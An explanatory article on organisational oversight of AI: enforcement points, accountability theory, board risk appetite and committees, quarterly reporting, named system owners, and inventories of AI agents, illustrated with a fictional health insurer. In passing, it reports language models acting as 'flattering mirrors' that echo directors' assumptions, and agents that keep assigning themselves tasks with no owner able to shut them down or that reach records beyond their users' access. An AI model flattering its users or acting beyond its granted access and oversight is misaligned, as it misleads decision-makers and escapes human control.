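# Human oversight of AI systems beyond technical controls: boards, named owners, reviews and their limits

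## What technical controls leave for people to decide

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it is likely to cause harm. Organisations use AI to screen job applicants, read medical scans and pay suppliers, and in each case somebody has to decide what the system is for and what happens when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

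Technical controls handle much of the daily supervision of an AI system by blocking actions, removing data from answers, writing logs and pausing tasks until someone approves them. They matter more with AI agents, which plan and carry out a task over several steps, because nobody can watch every step of every agent. But boards, managers, reviewers and auditors choose the rules that these controls apply.

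### A rule that software applies

An enforcement point is a place in a technical system where software applies a rule automatically, for example by blocking an action or holding it for approval. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers up to $10,000 without approval. If the agent tries to pay a $14,000 invoice, software compares the amount with the limit and holds the payment until a manager approves it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes this kind of arrangement, in which the agent works alone except at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

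Security engineers separate making a decision from enforcing it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy decision point as the part of a system that works out whether a request is allowable, and a policy enforcement point as the part that puts that decision into effect. In the example, comparing $14,000 with $10,000 is the decision and holding the payment is the enforcement. A company can easily have one without the other. An article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, describes businesses that can score risks and detect anomalies but have nothing in the live process that can interrupt the work. The article presents this as normal, though it gives no figures for how common it is. A log can't interrupt the work either, and only helps an investigator trace the $14,000 after it has been paid.

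### What the payment limit cannot settle

Even if the limit works perfectly, the company still has to decide whether an agent should be paying suppliers at all. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) examines a similar case, a purchasing agent subject to five requirements. One is that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, which software can enforce by checking a list before it creates each order. Another is that conduct must be "fair and contestable", which is too open-ended to turn into an automatic check. Three of the five requirements suit automatic enforcement well and a fourth suits it in part. The case suggests that technical controls are useful, but that people still have to judge the requirements most open to dispute.

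A finance director may have chosen the $10,000 figure after some thought, or an engineer may have left the vendor's default in place. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes organisations that carefully document their human approval hierarchies but leave the configuration of their agents to a mixture of vendor defaults and individual engineers' decisions. It argues that these organisations have moved their exposure to a place their existing controls do not reach. It proposes keeping control over an agent's design away from whoever gains most from a lack of scrutiny, though its author acknowledges a professional interest in holding the role this would restrict.

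Who can change the rule matters at least as much as who sets it. If someone raises the limit to $50,000, the enforcement point will apply the new figure as reliably as the old one. According to ISACA, most businesses have not settled who owns this layer, because parts of it look like security policy, parts look like engineering, and parts depend on a vendor.

Divided ownership also makes it hard to say who answers for harm. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the typical division, in which the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy. When somebody later challenges an action, no team can reconstruct who authorised it. Better records would show, for example, whose account approved a payment to a supplier, but the company has to decide beforehand whether that person, their manager or the head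 of finance owes the supplier an explanation.

Permissions also have to end at some point, and software can end some of them automatically. IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions last for a fixed time or a single session. It describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese company Tencent use. A user's permission for CodeBuddy to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command on the computer can last for the whole project. The software applies both settings automatically, but somebody decided how long each permission should last.

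Ending an agent's access is also a smaller step than withdrawing the company's approval of the whole use. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models, point out that vendors keep changing a model after release. The system that a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. Software can detect a new version number, but someone with the authority to decide must judge whether the old approval still covers the new version.

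*Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to stop is useless if nothing can carry it out. But a working stop mechanism does not provide any of those four conditions. For example, a manager may have the authority to decide on payments held for review but only ten seconds for each, which is too little time.

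### What accountability means

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, complained that the word had become a container for every good intention, and proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, the forum being a person or body such as a court, a parliament or a superior. It has three parts:

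- The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct.
- The forum can question the actor and judge the answers.
- The actor may face consequences.

Suppose the agent in the payment example pays a forged invoice. The head of finance has to explain to the audit committee how it happened. The committee can ask why the limit was $10,000 and recommend that the head of finance lose control of the system.

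Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens argues that they do, because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish. The body that asks the questions also need not be the one that acts on the answers. A public audit office, for instance, can expose waste but usually relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Internal auditors in a company are in a similar position.

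Applying this to AI raises the question of who the actor is. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the three parts to AI itself, and objects that people cannot question much of today's AI, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) takes the actors to be people, groups and organisations, such as developers (organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them in their own work). IMDA likewise holds that the organisations deploying agents, and the humans overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Treating people and organisations as the actors is more practical for someone designing an organisation, because a fine or a dismissal affects a company or a manager, while it is far from clear what would count as a consequence for software.

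Responsibility is one of three related words often used in place of accountability, and the differences have practical effects. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* uses "responsibility" for obligations that someone defines in advance, as when a job description puts supplier payments under the head of finance. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, also uses the word for the causal link between an actor and an outcome. In either sense, a person can be responsible for a system for years without anyone requiring an explanation.

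The OECD uses "liability" to mean the adverse legal consequences of someone's actions or failure to act. A company can pay damages for a harm without anyone inside it having to explain that harm.

Transparency means making information available. Bovens treats it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call transparency on its own "publication without consequence", which fits a company that publishes an annual report on its AI systems and takes no questions.

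An enforcement point also falls outside the definition. Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which includes every means of directing conduct, from direct orders to financial incentives. Blocking a payment is a form of control in which nobody explains their conduct to anyone, so a company can add many enforcement points without becoming more accountable.

The three teams in the earlier example face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Several people shape a decision and move on before its faults appear, and an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. The outsider can hold the whole organisation responsible, which avoids the search for a culprit. Blaming the person at the top is also simple, but can be unfair to someone who knew nothing. Bovens finds it morally most satisfactory to judge each person by their actual contribution, but this requires the knowledge that the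 outsider lacks.

### Who can see and who can stop

Oversight combines monitoring with intervention. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control. Their main example is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong result can override it for that patient. A clinical safety officer tracks the tool's errors across many patients, and the clinical lead can suspend its use for a whole category of cases. One person may hold more than one of these roles.

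In most organisations that use AI, the work falls to people at five levels, whose actual powers depend on what the organisation or the law has given them:

- A case reviewer, who checks individual outputs before or after they take effect, sees one case at a time and can stop or correct that one outcome.
- The accountable owner, the named person who answers for a system throughout its use, sees its overall results and the complaints about it, and can restrict or suspend it.
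- Risk and audit functions see patterns across many cases and systems, and while risk staff may be able to withhold approval, internal auditors can only report what they find.
- The board sees what managers and auditors bring to it, and can end a use altogether or replace the people in charge of it.
- Outside bodies, among them regulators, courts, external auditors and the firms that certify management systems, see what the law or a contract opens to them, and few besides regulators and courts can order anyone to stop.

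The people who see an AI system's work in the most detail have the least power to act on what they see. A case reviewer who finds the same error twenty times can correct it each time but cannot end the system's use. The board can, but it will not hear of the error unless someone reports it.

Internal auditors call the usual division of these duties within an organisation the three lines: those who run a risk, those who set limits and challenge the first group, and the internal auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in July 2026, mainly for boards, according to its *Statements of Position*. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk specialist Norman Marks objects that the description of the second group is now wide enough to include much of a company.

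There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated only 28 of the 122 studies they reviewed as high quality, and found that writers commonly call for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. They also note that a governance committee can meet without any record of it changing a decision to deploy. Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The exercise tested whether the template was practical, but did not measure whether oversight reduced harm.

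### An invented health insurer

The health insurer in this example is fictional, and its figures are invented. It bought an AI system from a vendor to assess claims. The system assesses 40,000 claims a month and recommends refusing 4,000 of them. Four case reviewers check the recommended refusals, with a total of 480 working hours a month. The vendor updates the model about every six weeks.

An enforcement point could reliably hold each of the 4,000 refusals until a reviewer confirms it. The insurer would still have to decide whether a machine should recommend refusing medical claims at all, and who may change the settings that make it recommend more or fewer refusals. It would also need to name someone to explain a wrongful refusal to the patient and the regulator. If the insurer approved the system at the start of January, someone would have to decide whether that approval still held when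 the vendor's next update arrived around the middle of February.

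## What the board decides and what it has to be told

A board of directors oversees a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. Most directors outside the executive team work part-time and never see an individual claim or payment. The board decides how much risk the company may take with AI, chooses which systems need its approval, and delegates the detailed work to a committee. Directors then read and question managers' reports. If the process works, they can later point to something managers did differently because of it.

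### Setting the limits

A board first decides its risk appetite, which is the kinds and amounts of risk it will accept. If the fictional insurer's board declares a "low appetite for AI risk", managers can't tell whether they are within it. The board could instead state that at most 3% of refusals may be wrong, and that managers must restrict the claims system if the share goes higher. Directors may be uncomfortable setting this limit, because it means accepting that some patients will wrongly go unpaid. But the insurer also made mistakes when people assessed every claim, and probably nobody had set a limit for those.

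*How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) advises boards to also count the risk of not moving boldly enough. If the insurer now pays a claim in two days instead of nine, its board should give that some weight. But the faster payments go to patients with simple, valid claims, while the mistaken refusals go to other patients. Directors who look only at the average could approve a system that treats a minority badly.

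The board can also rule out some uses regardless of their benefits. The insurer's directors might forbid the system from refusing a claim without a person's confirmation, or from considering a patient's past complaints. An enforcement point can block unconfirmed refusals, but the ban on considering past complaints is harder to enforce because the vendor built the model and the insurer may not know what influences its output.

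Directors who meet a few times a year can't approve every AI tool, so they need a rule for which ones come to them. Possible harm to people is a better test than the price of the contract, since cheap software can refuse thousands of claims. The insurer's board could decide on any system that can cost a patient money, and let managers approve a tool that sorts incoming post. Managers might still describe a large project as several small ones, or let a system that once gave advice start making decisions. A list of everything managers approved on their own would help directors notice either problem.

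Financial supervisors have begun to write down such duties. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks effectively and with clear accountabilities, which includes setting a clear risk appetite. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS also expects firms to manage the risks of third-party AI. An insurer in Singapore therefore could not leave those risks to its vendor.

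MAS's November 2025 consultation draft suggests how much detail a supervisor may look for. It covered risk thresholds, allowed and disallowed uses, and incident reporting, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). MAS proposed comprehensive measures for firms that build AI into their business processes and basic policies for the rest (Mondaq, *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*). The final guidelines keep the principle that effort should match risk.

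Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and another year to meet those on life-cycle controls and capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. This order makes sense because managers can't build controls around a limit the board hasn't set. But a firm that does only the minimum could spend a year with an approved risk appetite and incomplete controls over individual systems. Tan reports that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for AI agents.

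### Choosing a committee

Large companies differ in whether a committee or the full board oversees AI. In *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a study for the investor adviser Glass Lewis, Wenger read the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of about a hundred very large US companies. Shareholders receive these documents before a company's annual meeting. Wenger found that 54% of the companies disclosed that their board oversaw AI. Of those, 63% gave the task to a committee, most commonly audit or technology, and 37% kept it with the full board.

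The argument for having the full board oversee AI is that AI can change what a company sells and whom it employs, and those questions belong to all the directors. The full board can also end a use of AI without referring the matter to anyone else. However, its time is limited. AI may get twenty minutes on an agenda that also includes the budget and an acquisition, so directors can hear a presentation but rarely have time to examine it.

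When a company extends an existing committee's work to cover AI, the audit committee usually takes it on, according to Henderson and Smith in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, an August 2026 report for the accounting firm EY. Audit committees already hear from internal auditors and know how to ask for evidence. They also oversee the company's accounts, where AI errors may not appear as losses. At the insurer, a wrong refusal raises profit until the patient appeals, so a committee that watches for unexpected costs would have no reason to notice it.

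A risk committee suits an insurer or a bank because it already compares reported figures with limits the board has set. But directors have to check what "risk" covers. If it means only risk to the company, a wrongly refused patient matters only when the refusal could lead to a fine or bad publicity. The insurer's limit on wrong refusals avoids this by counting harm to patients directly.

Technology committees are less common but growing. Henderson and Smith found them at 17% of S&P 500 companies (a wider group of large US companies), up from 10% in 2018. Their members have more time for technical questions, such as how a vendor tested an update. Citigroup's technology committee, one of Wenger's examples, reviews AI trends that could affect the bank's strategy and oversees its policies on generative AI. The same directors therefore see both the opportunity and the controls, but this may also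 make them slow to stop a project they supported.

Some boards divide AI oversight among committees. At Lockheed Martin, the defence manufacturer, the full board keeps primary oversight of AI. Its audit committee discusses AI in finance and accounting, another committee covers classified programmes, and the governance committee oversees a plan that includes ethics training for AI developers. This lets directors oversee the subjects they know, but the committees could overlook a system that spans several subjects.

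The insurer could sensibly have its risk committee monitor the limit on wrong refusals and its audit committee check that the figures are sound. The full board would still decide risk appetite and prohibited uses. The board should write this into the committees' charters, as 49% of US investors wanted companies to do in a 2024 Glass Lewis survey that Wenger cites. Otherwise each committee may assume that the other has dealt with a problem.

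### A quarterly report for the insurer

Managers can fill a report with accurate figures that give directors nothing to decide. The table compares such a report of activity with a more useful one. Both cover the claims system's first quarter, January to March, and both use invented figures.

| Subject | Report of activity | Report the board can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | Three AI systems are live. 94% of staff have finished their AI training. | Three systems are live, and only the claims system can cost a patient money. The vendor updated its model in mid-February and again in late March. |
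| Decisions affected | The system assessed 120,000 claims. Average time to payment fell from nine days to two. | The system recommended 12,000 refusals. Reviewers confirmed 11,400 and rejected 600. |
| Reversals on appeal | Staff answered 98% of appeals on time. | 900 patients appealed and 360 of them won (40%). In the year before the system arrived, 25% won. |
| Errors that nobody appealed | No entry | Internal auditors rechecked 200 refusals, chosen at random from those that nobody had appealed, and found 12 wrong (6%). |
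| Incidents | The AI working group met six times and closed 14 incidents. | After the February update, the system sent 310 urgent claims to the ordinary queue for nine days. A reviewer noticed by chance. |
| Overdue reviews | Managers completed seven reviews. | The review of the February update is a month overdue. The March update arrived before it had begun. |

The 40% in the appeals row is the share of appeals that patients won, and patients who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't. The rate could rise because the system got worse, or because the insurer began to explain its refusals more clearly and more patients with good cases appealed. A low number of appeals is not reassuring if the process is long and the patients are ill.

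The random sample helps estimate how many wrong refusals went unappealed. Nobody appealed 10,500 of the 11,400 refusals, and if 6% of those 10,500 were wrong, about 630 patients lost money without appealing. Adding the 360 who won their appeals gives 990 wrong refusals, or 8.7% of the total. A sample of 200 is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 13%, but even 6% is double the board's limit of 3%.

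The directors could then ask why reviewers confirmed refusals that were later overturned on appeal, and how long the reviewers had for each one. They could also ask who accepted the March update before the review of the February one was finished, and what it would cost to return the claims with the most errors to manual assessment. Managers should bring a proposal, since the system has crossed a limit and the board has already said that they must restrict it.

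The minutes should record the answers and what changed. "The board noted the report" shows only that a meeting took place. A better entry would record that the risk committee told managers to assess the worst-affected type of claim by hand until they finished the overdue review, and set 30 April as the deadline. The next quarterly report could open by stating whether managers did this. If a board has gone two years without delaying, restricting or ending any AI system, it should at least ask whether the quality of the proposals explains that.

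### What the surveys count

Counts of how many boards oversee AI vary widely. ISS, another firm that advises investors, reports in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) that only 245 (8%) of 3,048 US companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 share indexes disclosed board-level oversight of AI as of January 2026. Wenger's figure was 54%. In Europe, Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, also for Glass Lewis, found board oversight of AI at around seven in ten large companies.

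Company size explains much of the difference. The Russell 3000 includes thousands of companies far smaller than those in the S&P 100. If ISS and Glass Lewis had used the same definition, the S&P 100 would account for 54 of the 245 companies that ISS found, and only about 6% of the other 2,948 would disclose oversight. Sector also matters. Five sectors, led by industrials and information technology, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the companies ISS found.

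Figures for AI policies follow a similar pattern. ISS found policies at 9% of its companies. Castro and colleagues found them at about 21% of the Russell 1000, which leaves out smaller companies, up from around 15% a year earlier. Wenger found them at 45% of the S&P 100, but she also counted clear descriptions of the ethical considerations that govern a company's use of AI. ISS says it counted policies for developing, deploying and monitoring AI, which sounds stricter.

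The counts of expert directors differ for similar reasons. Henderson and Smith report that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. ISS, which covered a much larger group of companies, found "specialized AI skills" on 16% of boards. The 37% figure can also overstate how much expertise boards have, because only 5% of S&P 500 directors had AI experience. On boards of eleven people, that would mean one or two such directors at each company that had any.

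None of these figures came from a test of what directors know, so it is hard to say how much of the rise since 2022 reflects new knowledge. Some companies have surely recruited people who understand AI. But Henderson and Smith describe companies highlighting their directors' relevant experience because investors want to see it, and a company can do that by rewriting a biography.

ISS goes further than its data allow when it infers that most of these companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum", because it only counted disclosures. Companies may have strict internal policies that they haven't published, particularly if no rule requires them to, or may publish statements that their engineers have never read. The low figures are good evidence that investors can't see much, but weaker evidence about what boards do.

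Wenger's closer look at individual companies has the same problem. Meta named a committee to oversee AI but did not disclose its directors' skills or any continuing training for them. Citigroup identified no AI experts on its board but described director training that includes AI. Lockheed Martin disclosed both its oversight structure and its expert directors, and faced no shareholder proposals on AI. Wenger suggests that this may reflect good disclosure and engagement with investors. But there were only nine proposals about companies' use of AI in the whole 2025 season, several of them at Meta, so almost every other company in the country also faced none.

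Investors have mostly asked for disclosure. In the 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65% of US investors said all companies should clearly disclose how their boards oversee AI, while 46% said the board or one of its committees should oversee it. Investors' methods for assessing AI issues are still loose. In the 2025 survey, 67% judged these issues case by case and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy for them. A company can satisfy many of these investors with a well-written paragraph. They would learn more from the number of AI projects the board had delayed, restricted or ended, but none of these surveys included that figure.

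### Directors who depend on managers

A sceptic could accept the insurer's model report but object that no manager would write it. Managers decide what goes into board papers, and the people who bought the claims system have little reason to commission a sample of its mistakes. Company law largely accepts that boards depend on managers for information. Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026 that boards have long had a right to rely on management's reports, because boards may delegate the daily running of the company.

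Cutter's *Bridging the Board–Management Gap with AI* (2025) adds the usual condition that no red flags have appeared, and warns that the gap between what managers and directors know can be severe. The condition is weaker than it looks because managers also have a large say in whether a red flag reaches the board. Directors can be sued for ignoring a warning, but those who received only the activity report would see faster payments and punctual answers to appeals, with no warning of a problem.

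Expert directors can narrow the gap somewhat. Someone who understands statistics would notice that the activity report had no error rate, and someone who had built AI systems would ask how the vendor tested its update. ISS worries that many boards rely on a "lone expert", and only 128 companies in the five leading sectors had two or more directors with AI skills. On a board with one expert, the other directors may defer to that person. ISS also found that AI policies were more common where boards had AI skills, but large companies may be more likely to have both, and many boards with an expert disclosed no policy.

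A director who is an expert in machine learning still has to be told how many of the insurer's patients went unpaid in March, and a director who once ran a claims department might ask more useful questions. Henderson and Smith similarly argue that oversight depends on more than technical credentials. They recommend continuing training and independent outside perspectives for the whole board.

Outside advisers can compare the insurer with other companies and have no project to defend. But if managers hire them and choose the documents they see, the advisers depend on managers as much as the directors do. Their advice would be more useful if the board appointed them itself and let them pick the claims files they examine.

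The newest answer is to give directors AI tools of their own. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI gives boards analytical abilities once concentrated within management, and that investors and courts may come to expect more of directors as a result. She works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, so she has a commercial interest in the argument. It is still plausible, because a tool that processes 400 pages of board papers overnight could find a contradiction that a part-time director would miss.

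The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Using AI in the Boardroom* (2025) cites a PwC survey of 556 directors, in which 35% said their boards had brought AI into their oversight work. Uses included following trends, preparing for meetings, evaluating performance figures and testing strategy. Jørgensen cites a July 2026 Deloitte finding that nearly half of public companies had yet to formally enable or standardise AI use in board activities.

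Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, describes a director who asks an AI tool to argue against every acquisition the company proposes, which spares colleagues an awkward job. This is a better use of the tool than asking it whether a plan looks sound. Board Agenda's *Is AI telling you the truth* (2026) calls language models "flattering mirrors" that return directors' assumptions without rigorous challenge. This varies with the model and the question, but directors who all consult the same tool could easily mistake its agreement for independent support. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, told Birchall he fears AI could be a new source of groupthink.

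The more basic limit is that the tool can only work from what it is given to read. Given the insurer's activity report, a good tool would flag that nobody had measured wrong refusals, and a director could then demand the figure. It couldn't find the 12 bad decisions in the auditors' sample, because they aren't in the board's papers. Directors could connect the tool to the claims database, but they would then be close to running the claims department, and someone would have to check the tool's conclusions. If managers also use AI to write their reports, the board's summary could repeat a mistake that no person had caught at either stage.

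The law firm Goodwin (2026) concludes that tools which shape what directors rely on become part of the board's own reporting system. It says boards should be as disciplined with these tools as they expect managers to be, with approved tools, defined controls and periodic review.

A few organisations have given AI a vote on the board. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appointed an AI board member called SKAI in 2025, and Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful. The human directors still have to answer for the board's decisions, however well SKAI votes.

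The insurer's cheapest improvement would be to give its board information that doesn't pass through the managers responsible for the claims system. The audit committee could get the random sample directly from internal auditors, and ask the regulator or an ombudsman for the complaints they receive. Directors could also spend an afternoon with the four case reviewers, without their manager present, and ask what happens when they disagree with the system.

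## Naming one person who answers for each system

The fictional insurer's risk committee told managers to assess the worst-affected claims by hand, but it did not say which manager was responsible. The director of claims could wait for IT to change the system's settings, while IT waited for the director to find the staff. Naming an accountable owner prevents this. The owner can delegate the work but must make sure it gets done, and must explain to the board if it doesn't.

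Each system's owner should be a person, because a committee can't question a department. Naming someone achieves little unless they also have a defined scope, enough information to judge the system, a budget, authority to stop it, and a way to hand over the role when they leave. Otherwise, they take the blame for problems they couldn't see or fix.

### A register entry for the claims system

An ownership register lists an organisation's AI systems and the person who answers for each. The example below, with invented people and figures, shows how the insurer's entry for its claims system might look on 15 April.

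| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims assessment system, bought from a vendor. It runs the late-March update. |
| Purpose | Recommends paying or refusing medical claims. It may not refuse a claim without a person's confirmation. |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, director of claims. She signed for the system on 1 January. |
| Scope | Every claim from arrival to the end of any appeal, including the system's settings and the reviewers' workload. The finance director owns the software that sends payments. |
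| Information | Weekly figures on refusals, reviewers' rejections and appeals. A quarterly random sample from internal audit. The vendor's test results ten working days before each update. |
| Budget | 480 reviewer hours a month, and a reserve for 520 more. |
| Authority to stop | Marsh can suspend the system's refusals, for one type of claim or for all, without asking anyone. So can the chief risk officer. If the share of wrong refusals has passed the board's 3% limit, only the risk committee can lift the suspension. |
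| Vendor's contact | A named product manager, who must answer Marsh's questions within two working days. |
| Open problems | Wrong refusals are above the limit. The review of the February update is overdue. Staff are assessing the worst-affected type of claim by hand. |
| Handover | Tom Ashby, claims operations manager, acts when Marsh is away. If she leaves, her successor must read the open problems and sign. If nobody signs within five working days, the system's refusals stop. |

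The insurer could have chosen its head of IT, who understands the software better but can't hire reviewers or change the appeals process. The drawback of choosing Marsh is that she has a reason to play down errors, because faster payments make her department look good. The chief risk officer can therefore also suspend refusals.

Adobe has a similar arrangement, which its head of AI and data governance describes in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Every AI system has a named owner, and problems can go up to a central steering committee that reports to the trust and security organisation. The person who can say no therefore doesn't report to someone who benefits from releasing the product.

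Authority to stop a system also depends on having another way to do its work. If a person needs 15 minutes to assess a claim from scratch, the 4,000 refusals the system recommends each month would take 1,000 hours. The four reviewers supply 480 hours and the reserve pays for the other 520, so Marsh can suspend the system's refusals and still give patients an answer. She could not switch off the whole system, because all 40,000 claims would take 10,000 hours and the insurer no longer employs enough people.

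### How many owners can stop a system

A survey by Schellman, a firm that audits and certifies companies' controls, found that the chief information officer (CIO) or head of IT decides which AI to buy and adopt at 42% of organisations (*The Enterprise Accountability Gap*, 2026). *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites the survey but reports the 42% as the share of organisations that give authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the CIO, and says this person often can't halt a deployment. Schellman's published summaries of the survey contain no finding about authority to halt, so the 42% is not evidence about it.

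EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 business leaders at large US technology companies. In the poll, 50% said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt important projects that failed safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said a halt needed the board or chief executive to intervene or approve. The question was about governance leaders, who may oversee hundreds of systems, and the answers show what respondents believe rather than what happened when someone tried to halt a project.

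Other surveys suggest that many organisations haven't worked out the practical details. In a 2026 ISACA poll of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related jobs, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be ultimately responsible for harm. Some of their employers may have clear arrangements that the respondents hadn't heard of, but that is also a problem, since these are the people who would deal with an incident.

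The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) comes closest to giving the owner's own view. Two-thirds of the 2,000 technology chiefs surveyed said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. Seniority also seems to affect whether people think ownership is clear. In a poll of 116 directors and executives reported by Fortune (2026), those closest to putting AI into practice were the least convinced that anyone clearly owned the decisions. The sample is small, but a chief executive who thinks ownership is settled should probably check with more junior colleagues.

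None of these figures comes from asking system owners whether they could stop their own systems. An organisation can test this more easily by having each owner suspend their system for an hour and recording what happens.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed, as Bovens later did, and to ask whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

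After the February update, the insurer's system sent 310 urgent claims to the ordinary queue. A vendor's engineer had changed the model, somebody in IT had installed the update, and the staff who should have reviewed it were behind schedule. Marsh did none of these things, but because she owns the system, the risk committee knows to ask her, and she has to find out what each of the others did. It is also fair to hold her responsible for the lack of any alarm when urgent claims went to the wrong queue.

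Naming an owner therefore solves the practical half of Thompson's problem, that nobody has to explain, but it doesn't establish who was at fault. If the committee treats Marsh's ownership as proof of fault, it repeats the mistake of blaming the person at the top.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they understand how it will behave and can control it. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't predict its behaviour, even in principle, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible for it. There may then be no one at fault, whereas with many hands the people at fault exist but are hard to identify.

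The gap is narrower for the claims system than this suggests. Nobody could have predicted that it would wrongly refuse a particular patient in March, but everyone knew it would make some wrongful refusals, and the board had set a limit on how many. Marsh accepted that risk when she signed. She can answer for whether the insurer measured the errors, kept them under the limit and paid the patients it had wronged. The system changes only when the vendor updates it, so the insurer can test each version, which would be harder if the system kept learning as it worked.

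Part of Matthias's argument still holds. Suppose Marsh tests the update properly, watches the figures and has enough reviewers, and a patient still goes without treatment because of an error that no reasonable test would have found. Marsh owes the patient an explanation and the insurer owes the patient money, but it would be unfair to say that she did wrong, even though she is the system's named owner.

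### Vendors and abandoned agents

The insurer's vendor decides how the model works and when to change it, while the insurer decides what to use it for, which settings to choose and how many people check the results. Each can plausibly blame the other for a wrong refusal. Marsh can answer for the insurer's decisions, but she has no authority over the vendor's engineers and will see their test results only if the contract gives her that right. The contract should also let her delay an update and name someone at the vendor who has to respond.

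UK financial regulation clearly holds firms responsible to their customers. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*, an accounting firm's guide to a 2026 review of AI in retail finance, says that firms cannot delegate this responsibility to algorithms, vendors or specialists. This is sensible for patients, who have no contract with the vendor, but it also means that an insurer with weak bargaining power answers for a model it can barely inspect.

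AI agents create a further problem, because an employee can build one in an afternoon without telling anyone. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in AI governance at companies expanding their use of agents. Some companies had thousands of agents that nobody monitored. Agents usually ran with their creators' permissions, so an employee without access to health records could see them by using an agent built by a colleague with access. The specialists also feared agents that kept giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and ten interviews can't show how common these problems are.

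Suppose an analyst at the insurer builds an agent that asks hospitals for missing documents, then leaves for another job. If the agent runs under her account, it may stop when IT closes the account, and claims will stall without anyone knowing why. If the agent has its own account, it may carry on for years, reading medical records and sending emails for a project that has ended.

Nearly all of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees agreed that companies should start with an inventory of agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. They also wanted a card for each agent that lists the tools and other agents it works with, how independently it acts, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. The insurer could connect this inventory to its staff records. When an employee resigned, their manager would receive a list of that employee's agents and either take over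 or shut down each one. Software could suspend any agent not owned by a current employee.

Keeping one owner per agent becomes harder as companies use more agents. The IBM survey found that companies expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. If 50 managers divided these equally, each would own about 33, which is too many to follow closely. It may be better for one person to own a whole process, such as collecting documents, and every agent that works on it. Only 54% of organisations testing or using agents had assigned clear roles and accountability for agents' decisions, according to Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026).

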